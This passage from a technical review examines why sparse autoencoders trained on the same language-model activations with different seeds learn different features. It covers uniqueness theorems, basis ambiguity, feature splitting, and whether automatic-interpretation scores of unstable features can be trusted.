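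Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured agreement with the true features, though, not agreement between seeds. An SAE with 4,096 features cannot represent 16,384 true ones separately, so two SAEs could score equally well by recovering different subsets. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best in the standard version of the benchmark, yet Song and colleagues found them much less consistent across seeds than TopK or gated SAEs on Pythia and Gemma.

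## Why do dictionaries trained on the same activations differ?

Two SAEs can learn different dictionaries because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, or because one fits best and training often misses it. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds. Most of these explanations start from sparse coding theory, which gives conditions under which only one dictionary can fit.

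### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose a dictionary D may use at most k features per input. D satisfies the spark condition at k if two different coefficient vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same result:

Dz = Dz′ only if z = z′

Equivalently, every set of 2k decoder vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The toy dictionary from earlier has decoder vectors for "blue" (1, 0), "square" (0, 1) and "blue square" (0.6, 0.8). It satisfies the condition for k = 1, because no two of these vectors lie on the same line. It fails for k = 2, because the vector (0.6, 0.8) could be either "blue square" with a coefficient of 1 or "blue" at 0.6 plus "square" at 0.8.

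Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the condition makes the dictionary itself unique if every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k dictionary vectors and the data include enough examples of every combination of k features. Any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data exactly, with at most k active features per input, then has the same vectors up to order and scale.

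In the toy case with k = 1, the data lie on three lines through the origin, so any dictionary of three vectors that reconstructs them must have one vector along each line. With k = 2, the data fill the plane. Any two non-parallel vectors can then reconstruct every point if coefficients may be negative, so many different dictionaries fit the data equally well.

### Conditions that real SAEs cannot meet or check

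Song and colleagues apply this theorem to TopK SAEs. Two of them must learn the same dictionary if both reconstruct the data perfectly, the data cover enough combinations, and each encoder returns z when given Dz, for every z with at most k nonzero entries. This round-trip property guarantees the spark condition. If two such vectors z produced the same Dz, the encoder would have to return both for a single input, which no function can do.

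Real SAEs do not meet these conditions. The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, but on GPT-2 the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left 10.8% of the variance unexplained at k = 64. ReLU, gated and JumpReLU SAEs do not fix the number of active features, and Song and colleagues say that extending the guarantee to them would need new techniques.

Coverage of feature combinations is a bigger problem. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each combination of k features are enough to recover the true features. That is 4 × 560 = 2,240 examples for 16 features and k = 3, and about 10^182 for 16,384 features and k = 64. Far fewer might be enough, since the theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary. But nobody can check whether a training set covers the right combinations, because nobody can observe the true features.

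Checking the spark condition directly would mean testing every set of 128 decoder vectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard shortcut for a related theorem, which requires the cosine between any two decoder vectors to be smaller in absolute value than 1/(2k − 1), or 0.008 for k = 64. But by the Welch bound, any 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions include at least one pair whose cosine is 0.035 or more in absolute value. So every dictionary of this size fails the shortcut test, including any that satisfy the spark condition. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that recovering the true dictionary takes strong structural assumptions even when the data contain no noise.

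### The same dictionary with different active features

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input. A small version of their construction, with k = 2, has four decoder vectors:

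(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447), (0.447, 0.894)

One encoder could write the vector (1, 1) as the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second could use the other two vectors, each with a coefficient of about 0.745. Both reconstructions are exact, but they share no active features.

The theorem only shows that such dictionaries exist. Its construction puts all the decoder vectors in a k-dimensional subspace, which would make a very poor SAE. Still, something similar happens in practice. On Pythia 160M, matched decoder vectors from two TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active features (intersection size divided by union size) averaged only 0.40.

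A classical condition called the restricted isometry property rules out this ambiguity. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z and some small δ, so that no combination of features nearly cancels out. There are far too many combinations to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the features that two actual inputs activate between them. For a set S of features, their measure amounts to

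R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ cos²(d_i, d_j)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features in S. It is zero if the decoder vectors are perpendicular. For the last two vectors in the example, which have a cosine of 0.8, it is 0.64.

They then prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients if both satisfy the relaxed condition and reconstruct almost every input well. The proof also requires that the features occur in varied combinations, with no two always active together, and with varied coefficients. The difference between the two SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

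The condition can be measured, but it does not seem to be what limits agreement between real dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues added a training penalty on R(S) to AbsTopK SAEs, which allow negative coefficients. On Pythia 160M, R(S) fell from 0.183 to 0.114, but the average decoder cosine similarity between seeds also fell slightly, from 0.873 to 0.858.

### What happens when the width is right

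Synthetic data can show whether training finds the unique dictionary when one exists. Song and colleagues drew 16 random true features in 8 dimensions and made 50,000 examples with 3 features each. This setting closely meets the theorem's conditions, because any 6 random vectors in 8 dimensions are independent and about 45,000 random examples are enough to make the dictionary unique with 95% probability. With 16 features and k = 3, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary. ReLU SAEs peaked at 0.72 during training and ended at 0.63.

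The ReLU score is even worse than it looks, because random vectors in 8 dimensions are often close together. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 vectors would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAEs had recovered almost nothing by the end.

The comparison may not have been fair to ReLU, though. The true coefficients were Gaussian, so half of them were negative. ReLU needs two features for a concept that can take either sign, so it needed 32 features but had only 16. In their proof, Song and colleagues describe a TopK encoder that keeps negative scores. If their experiment used the same encoder, 16 features were enough for TopK.

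Nelson and colleagues' larger synthetic test suggests this matters a lot. Their data had 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, again with Gaussian coefficients. Ordinary TopK SAEs with 4,096 features reached an average decoder cosine of 0.61 between seeds, while AbsTopK SAEs reached 0.94. TopK therefore does not guarantee a reproducible dictionary, even when the data is clean and the width appears to match the number of true features.

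### Too many features or too few

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features to recover 80 true ones. The SAEs recovered the true features well (0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77). The researchers attribute the disagreement to selection ambiguity, in which SAEs trained from different seeds learn different near-copies of the same true feature. When they ranked the learned features by similarity to the true ones, the similarity stayed high well beyond the 80th feature.

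When the SAEs had 80 features to represent 800 true ones, recovery (0.75) and agreement (0.60) were both lower, which Song and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity. Chance again accounts for much of these scores. In companion tests with the same widths and 20-dimensional vectors, recovery was 0.74 and agreement was 0.62, while random directions would score roughly 0.67 and 0.5. The narrow SAEs had probably learned blends of true features more than a clean subset.

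For language models, Song and colleagues assume that SAEs have too few features overall. Even then, a wider SAE may not be more stable, because most of the additional features may go to rarer concepts, which SAEs also learn inconsistently. In most of Gerasimov and colleagues' comparisons, the stable fraction falls as width increases, which is therefore compatible with either problem.

Near-copies can be detected more directly, because they would have very similar decoder vectors within one SAE. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and colleagues looked for such pairs on Pythia 70M and found few at any value of k, including k = 256, where stability collapsed. Ambiguity in selecting between near-copies is therefore unlikely to have caused that collapse.

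### Why SAEs learn rare concepts inconsistently

Capacity can also be plentiful for some concepts and scarce for others within the same SAE. Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten groups of 80 and made the groups unequally common, with the most common one appearing ten times as often as the rarest. They then trained SAEs with 80 features. The number of features assigned to a group was roughly proportional to

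(frequency of the group)^1.34

A group ten times rarer thus received about 1/22 as many features. According to this fit, the most common group got about 36 of the 80 features and the rarest got fewer than two. When an SAE has two features for 80 concepts, small differences in the initial weights can easily change what those features represent. Rare concepts also provide less training signal because their features are seldom active.

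In a larger version with 400,000 true features, frequency had little effect on agreement between SAEs with 80 or 160 features. The effect was clear for SAEs with 1,000 features and extended over a wide range of frequencies for those with 10,000. This matches the trend with frequency on Pythia 160M.

Rarity explains average stability better than it explains the stability of individual features, since many frequent features have no match in a dictionary trained with another seed. Something besides rarity must make those features unstable.

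### Different bases for the same subspace

Two SAEs can represent the same region of activation space with different sets of directions, which is called basis ambiguity. In the toy plane, the concepts "blue" and "square" lie at 0 and 90 degrees. A dictionary with vectors at those angles can reconstruct every mixture of the two exactly without negative coefficients, but so can one with vectors at −15 and 105 degrees. The second dictionary reconstructs "blue" alone with coefficients of 1.115 and 0.299. If k = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, so the seed may determine which one the SAE learns.

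Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions a set of features spans using its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the i-th singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the vectors spread evenly over r dimensions, the effective rank is r. Dividing it by the 768 dimensions of the activation vector gave:

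| Features, by how often they recur in other SAEs | Effective rank / 768 | Approximate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| at most 5% (unstable) | 0.649 | 498 |
| at least 95% (stable) | 0.808 | 621 |
| at least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

All four sets contained the same number of features, so set size does not explain the difference. Unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, but several hundred dimensions is still a large space.

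The subspace also recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the r main directions of one SAE's unstable features captured almost as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own main directions did. This is impressive for small r but not for large r, because even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of a typical set of 768-dimensional vectors.

The researchers avoided this problem in a different test by training a classifier to identify unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. The classifier worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds as on the SAE it was trained on, with an F1 of about 0.73 for features that had never recurred. Unstable features therefore tend to point into the same recognisable region in every run.

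### A synthetic model of the shared subspace

To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane, forming a block of rank 2. Each example was the sum of 8 features, each with a coefficient of 1.

TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly under every seed. Features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The pattern was the same for other values of k and of the block's rank.

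The plane is difficult because it cannot satisfy the spark condition. With k = 8, the condition requires every set of 16 vectors to be linearly independent, but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. The SAEs learned unique features where the condition could hold, but unstable ones where it failed.

However, rotation within the plane cannot account for a probability as low as 0.25. With four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which just passes the 0.7 threshold. The learned features must have pointed partly out of the plane or covered it very unevenly. In a subspace of several hundred dimensions, rotation alone could leave features without a match, because covering all the directions would take an enormous number of features.

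A further test suggests that some of the instability came from how the SAEs learned, because the data contained enough information to identify the true directions in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples with exactly one active unstable feature, took the reconstruction error, and added that feature's decoder vector back. If the SAE reconstructed everything else correctly, the result is one of the true features in the plane. Clustering these vectors partly recovered the true directions. The method requires knowing how many directions to look for, and it did not lead to better SAEs.

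It is less certain that the same mechanism operates in language models. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it produces every unstable feature. Its strongest support is probably Paulo and Belrose's finding that the share of features with no match seemed to level off above zero as more seeds were compared. If SAEs were only drawing from a modest list of possible features, each one should eventually reappear. A continuous range of possible directions would produce the levelling off, but so would noise in training.

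### Concepts on curved surfaces

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of these ambiguous regions might come from the many concepts that vary continuously. A language model may represent such concepts along a curve or surface, which the paper calls a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation vector between neighbouring days changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use this geometry.

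An SAE could represent such a concept in at least two ways. It could use a small, fixed group of features that span the surface, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or it could tile the surface with features that each respond to one part. They also describe dilution, a messier form of tiling in which many overlapping features are active at each point. In synthetic data made of 48 known surfaces, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was about 4, the number of surfaces in each example. At larger k, the features became diluted.

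Bhalla and colleagues tested ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama and found dilution, in which reconstructing a surface took far more features than the surface had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that represented the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds should produce different features because one surface allows many equally good tilings. They do not report a test of this across seeds, but others could check one consequence, which is that features from different seeds may point in similar directions yet often activate on different inputs. For example, if eight features each cover 45 degrees of a circle centred on the origin, another SAE could shift all eight by 22.5 degrees. Each feature would still have a match with a cosine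 of 0.92, but the two would be active together on only a third of the inputs that activate either.

Different tilings of a simple loop should produce features that match in direction but not in activation. This pattern does not seem typical of stable features, since the activations of matched features on Pythia 70M were closely correlated. On more complicated surfaces, feature directions can differ more between tilings, so these surfaces could still account for some unstable features.

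### Features that split and merge

Discrete concepts can also be divided in more than one way. Leask and colleagues, for example, broke an Albert Einstein feature down into parts. Wider SAEs often replace a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

Feature splitting is usually studied by comparing dictionaries of different widths, but it can also cause differences between dictionaries of the same width. Suppose an SAE has general features for dates and for names, and room for one more. With one seed, the date feature might split into months and years, while with another, the name feature might split into first names and surnames. The two dictionaries could have the same reconstruction error and still differ in most of these features.

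If dictionaries differ because they split concepts differently, one dictionary should often contain something recognisably related to an unmatched feature in the other, such as a more general feature or a group of features that each cover part of it. Splitting would also help explain why wider SAEs often have a smaller fraction of stable features, since each additional feature creates more ways to divide the same concepts. But splitting does not by itself explain why unstable features should gather in a recurring subspace, unless the concepts that split most also share dimensions.

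### The puzzle of crowded features

Lim and colleagues found that in TopK SAEs, features with many close neighbours were more reproducible than features with few, although selection ambiguity, basis ambiguity and splitting all seem to imply the opposite.

Unequal capacity is one possible explanation. If common groups of related concepts get more than their share of features, the best-learned parts of the dictionary will also be the most crowded. However, crowding predicted stability about equally well at every level of activation frequency, and adding frequency to crowding improved the prediction only from 0.816 to 0.818. Frequent activation is therefore not what makes crowded features stable, but the capacity explanation could still hold, because a common group could consist of many features that each activate rarely.

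Lim and colleagues also take the correlation between matched coefficients as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation. But that correlation applies to matched features, while Gerasimov and colleagues' result concerns unmatched ones, so both can be true. Features can share a subspace of 500 dimensions and still be far apart within it, so a low effective rank does not imply crowding.

### Do these explanations account for the activation rules?

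The uniqueness theorem is a poor guide to which architecture is most reproducible. It applies most directly to TopK and assumes low reconstruction error. But on GPT-2, TopK is much less stable than ReLU at a similar L0, even though it reconstructs better.

Basis ambiguity gives a better explanation of the GPT-2 results. Return to the two toy dictionaries that reconstruct every mixture of "blue" and "square". For "blue" alone, the dictionary aligned with the concepts needs one feature with a coefficient of 1, while the other needs two features whose coefficients add up to 1.41. Each training objective treats this difference differently:

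| Objective | Aligned dictionary | Other dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | penalty λ | penalty 1.41λ |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | penalty λ | penalty 2λ |
| TopK, k = 1 | no error | some error |
| TopK, k = 2 | no error | no error |

Only TopK with k = 2 gives the dictionaries the same loss. A sparsity penalty can therefore favor one dictionary where a loose limit on active features does not. This would explain why ReLU and JumpReLU have fewer unstable features than TopK on GPT-2 at an L0 of about 60, and why TopK becomes less stable as k grows. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that the seed affects the result less under stronger sparsity constraints.

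BatchTopK fits this account less well. Its limit applies to a whole batch, so using one feature instead of two for "blue" leaves room for another feature on a different token. That should also favour the aligned dictionary, yet BatchTopK was no more stable than TopK. The account also does not predict the low ReLU scores on Pythia and Gemma, where dead and rare features probably matter more.

Curved concepts could add to the differences between architectures. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature was most active in each part of the space around the days of the week. TopK features divided this space by angle, while ReLU features divided it along straight boundaries. This agrees with the geometry that Hindupur and colleagues derived and gives a reason to expect different activation rules to produce different features, but we can't infer from it which rule's features should vary least between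 seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues reported the subspace results for TopK SAEs only. Repeating the analysis with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations would be a good test of basis ambiguity. If the sparsity penalty determines which basis an SAE learns, those SAEs should have reproducible features in the region where TopK features are unstable.

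## What do unstable features contribute, and can their written explanations be trusted?

Unstable features contribute little to an SAE's reconstruction on average, and their written explanations mostly describe how words are spelled. These explanations can still accurately describe when a feature activates, but a good explanation is weak evidence that the feature reflects something the language model has learned. Features get good explanations even in SAEs whose decoder vectors stay close to random directions, and in SAEs trained on a model with random weights.

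### Removing features from the reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues measured what unstable features contribute by removing some of them from a TopK SAE on GPT-2. Because a stable feature is active on 0.44% of tokens on average and an unstable one on 0.18%, they compared removing N random stable features with removing 4N random unstable ones. They repeated the draw ten times for each N. They removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

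They first measured the drop in explained variance. They then replaced GPT-2's activation vector at layer 7 with the reduced reconstruction, ran the remaining layers and recorded the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. On both measures, removing far fewer stable features had a much larger effect than removing 4N unstable ones, which had a small effect. The paper plots these results without stating values, so the size of the difference is hard to quote.

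Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Four unstable features are active 0.72 times per hundred tokens in total, compared with 0.44 times for one stable feature, so they removed about 1.6 times as many activations in the unstable condition and still did less damage. Unstable features must therefore matter less each time they are active, as well as being active less often.

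Smaller coefficients are probably part of the reason unstable features contribute less to reconstruction. Decoder vectors have length one, so if the SAE's remaining error is perpendicular to a feature's decoder vector, removing that feature when its coefficient is z adds z² to the squared error. A feature with half the coefficient then contributes a quarter as much. Gerasimov and colleagues found that large average coefficients were more common among stable features.

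### Small on average, but not on every input

The masking experiment does not show that an unstable feature is unimportant for a particular output. Suppose a feature is active on 0.18% of tokens, and removing it always cuts the probability of the correct next token from 50% to 5%. The loss on those tokens rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0018 × 2.3 ≈ 0.004. Anyone explaining one of the affected predictions would still need that feature.

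Random sampling also hides exceptions. If 10 of the roughly 1,600 unstable features in this SAE had large effects, a random draw of 400 would include only two or three of them, and the other features would dominate the result. The evaluation text matters too, because a feature for an unusual drug name will look useless on general web pages but may be essential on medical records.

A more informative test would measure the change in loss only on tokens where a feature is active and report the largest changes along with the mean. Without such a test, it is reasonable to ignore unstable features when estimating how well an SAE reconstructs typical text, but not when explaining why the model produced a particular answer.

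### How a feature gets its explanation

A dictionary has thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the explanations, a method called automatic interpretation. The model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. An evaluator, often the same model, then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The detection score is the share of correct predictions. In a variant called fuzzing, the evaluator predicts whether the feature is active on highlighted tokens.

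Both scores test whether someone with the description could predict when the feature is active, not whether the language model uses the feature for anything.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Paulo and Belrose scored each explanation on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not, so guessing gives 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, with only 14 passages per feature. By their description, two are among the passages that activate the feature most strongly, ten come from importance sampling, which normally selects passages that activate the feature, and two are random. An evaluator that always answered "yes" would then score about 12/14, or 0.86, which is higher than the 0.82 average they report for a standard TopK SAE. A perfect score is more informative than a good one, because the evaluator normally has to recognise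 the random passages too.

### Spelling and meaning

Stable features were much more likely to get perfect scores. The share of stable features with a detection score of 1 was about 4.5 times the share of unstable features. The content of the explanations also differed. Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in explanations that scored above 0.7, after grouping the features by how many of the other SAEs contained a match:

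| Word in the explanation | Match in 0–5% of SAEs | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose. But much of the change occurs between the first two columns. Features with a match in 5% to 10% of the other SAEs are still very unreliable, yet a fifth of their explanations contain "phrase". The focus on spelling is therefore strongest among features that almost never reappear in other SAEs, and it does not describe every feature below the stability threshold.

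A language model could learn to tell explanations of stable features from those of unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 100 labelled explanations, half from each group, without saying what the labels meant. It then labelled 88 of 100 new explanations correctly.

This would be less useful for filtering a whole dictionary, because stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one in this SAE. If GPT-5 were right 88% of the time for both kinds, only about 58% of the features it labelled unstable would be unstable. The estimate also leaves out the features between the two extremes, which are presumably harder to classify.

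One possible reason features for word fragments return less often is that there are many ways to group fragments such as "Tor", "Tro" and "wr", and a mistake in the grouping has little effect if each fragment is rare. This would not explain every unstable feature, since 11% of the explanations for stable features also mention substrings.

### Interpretable features that another seed misses

A feature can have an accurate explanation and still be missing from an SAE trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write and score explanations for every feature in two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8. Features that appeared across more seeds scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE scored well too.

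One example is a feature described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. The partner's explanation, which scored 0.56, was about single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A researcher with the first SAE could use this feature to study how Pythia processes legal citations, but a researcher with the second would have to look for the same information elsewhere.

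This pair is atypical. For low-similarity pairs, Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose examples with a high score in the first SAE and a low score in the second, but most low-similarity features had low or average scores. The pair still shows that a good score does not guarantee a match. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single training run probably misses a number of interpretable features.

A feature's absence from one SAE is also poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Both SAEs received the same activation vectors, so any information about legal citations was available to both. The second SAE may have spread it over several features or left it in the reconstruction error.

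### Do matched features get similar explanations?

If two features have similar decoder vectors, one would hope that their explanations are similar too. Song and colleagues tested this by pairing the features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M one to one. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each feature from the 10 passages that activated it most strongly. The same model then rated how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. They sampled 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity:

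| Cosine similarity | Pairs in this range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.336 to 0.580 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.580 to 1.000 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The ratings rise steadily with cosine similarity, and 83% of the pairs fall in the top range. Most features in these two SAEs would therefore get a similar explanation after retraining. The average rating, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 7.5.

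The result is less useful for choosing a matching threshold, because the top range runs from 0.58 to 1 and so cannot show whether pairs at 0.7 have explanations nearly as similar as those of pairs at 0.95. Song and colleagues' examples from the range below are mixed. Both features in one pair respond to the word "yellow", and the pair got a rating of 9, although a threshold of 0.7 would count them as different features. Another pair got a 5, with one explanation about cancer and other diseases and the other about scientific terms for important issues and processes.

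*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a worse example at a similar level of agreement. The encoder and decoder matchings both paired a feature for medical vocabulary with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In this range, someone would have to read both explanations to know whether the features have anything in common.

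Song and colleagues' method probably affects the ratings. GPT-4.1 may use similar wording for its explanations and then rate that wording as similar. It was also given only the strongest activations, so two features that differ on weaker ones could still get the same description. A useful baseline would be the rating for two explanations of the same feature, written from different passages. If this baseline were 8.5, the 8.28 would be close to the highest rating one could expect. A baseline of 9.8 would mean that retraining makes explanations less similar even for well-matched features.

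### Good explanations without a trained model

The strongest reason to distrust explanation scores is that features can score well even when there should be nothing meaningful for an SAE to find. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable fraction collapsed, but many features still got high detection scores. Automatic interpretation alone would not have revealed that the model was untrained.

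Spelling may again be part of the reason. A transformer with random weights still turns each token into its own vector, and that vector affects the activations at later layers. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for tokens such as "Tor", and an evaluator could predict the feature's activity from an accurate explanation. That explanation would not describe anything the model had learned, because the model was never trained.

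*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. One baseline fixes the decoder vectors at random directions, and another fixes the encoder vectors. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder vectors can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, 500 million training tokens and an L0 of 160.

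GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored explanations for 200 features per SAE, using 50 activating and 50 random passages for each. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. These scores come from one training run per SAE. The other tests used three:

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
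|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment or programming language. Causal editing tests whether changing some coefficients can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

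The paper's conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is a little too strong. Across two language models and several architectures, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the benefit of training is small compared with how much of the dictionary the baselines set at random.

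The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its encoder can learn freely and the 0.8 cosine limit lets each decoder vector turn by up to 37 degrees. By a rough calculation, the closest of 73,728 random vectors to a given concept starts at a cosine of about 0.1 and could reach 0.68 by turning that far, just below the usual threshold for a match. The paper argues that soft-frozen features cannot represent real concepts because a random vector has essentially no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of one, but a partial match might be enough for a good explanation.

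The result is more convincing under a stricter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lets the vectors turn by only 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the sparse probing score only to 0.637. The paper does not report explanation scores for this setting.

The sparse probing score does not measure whether individual features are reproducible, and the frozen decoder shows this most directly. Retraining a frozen-decoder model from a new seed would give it new random decoder vectors, almost none of which would match the old ones. Yet its score would probably be about 0.69 again, since it varied little across the three runs.

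The paper also helps explain why reconstruction can converge before dictionaries agree, as it did in Liu's experiments. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training (it ended at 0.86), while most decoder vectors had barely moved from their random starting directions.

### Scores level off before the features do

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with reference SAEs trained on 500 million to measure how much training data each kind of result needs. The experiments cover four architectures on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3-8B.

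The next table gives results for Gemma SAEs with about 16,000 features and an L0 of about 80. Loss recovered is 1 if replacing the activation vector with the reconstruction leaves the model's next-token loss unchanged, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as replacing the vector with zeros.

| SAE | Loss recovered: 5M | 50M | 500M | Explanation score: 5M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
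| ReLU | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| JumpReLU | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| BatchTopK | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.849 |

In every architecture, an SAE trained on 1% of the data comes within about 0.01 of the reference on loss recovered. Explanation scores show no clear trend in this table. Across all the Gemma settings, the scores were slightly lower at 5 million than at 500 million, by 0.020 for ReLU and 0.032 for BatchTopK. By 50 million, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

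More training data even made absorption worse in ReLU SAEs. Absorption occurs when a specific feature prevents a more general one from activating, as when the feature for "st" was active in place of the one for "s" in the earlier example. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million vectors scored 0.098 lower than those trained on 5 million. The difference for BatchTopK SAEs was smaller and not significant.

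The agreement between individual features changed much more. The paper uses Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which tests both encoder and decoder, with the usual threshold of 0.7. It reports these matches for ReLU and BatchTopK only:

| Model and SAE | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
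| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

For BatchTopK on Gemma, strict matches rose from 2% to 29% while most benchmark scores barely changed. A researcher who stopped training when the scores levelled off would have a dictionary very different from the one trained on 500 million tokens. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend on Pythia 70M.

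The percentages are harder to interpret than the trend because each one compares a small run with a large run, and the paper does not compare two runs of 500 million. If two such runs shared only 40% of their features, 29% would be close to the maximum, but if they shared 90%, most of the improvement would still be to come.

The SAEs also seem to have started from the same initial weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). If the runs had started from unrelated weights, the chance of this for any one pair would be at most about 1 in 16,000. As with Gemma Scope, shared initial weights would inflate the agreement, so the table probably overstates how many features would reappear with a new seed.

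Shared weights could also account for some of ReLU's lead. A dead feature that never moves from its starting direction would match its counterpart almost perfectly, and Song and colleagues found more dead features in ReLU SAEs than in TopK ones. The Qwen results fit this idea. At 5 million vectors, 22.9% of ReLU features pass a threshold of 0.5 and 18.6% pass 0.7, whereas the share of BatchTopK features drops from 7.3% to 1.1%. This explanation is a guess, but repeating the comparison with different seeds and without dead features would test it.

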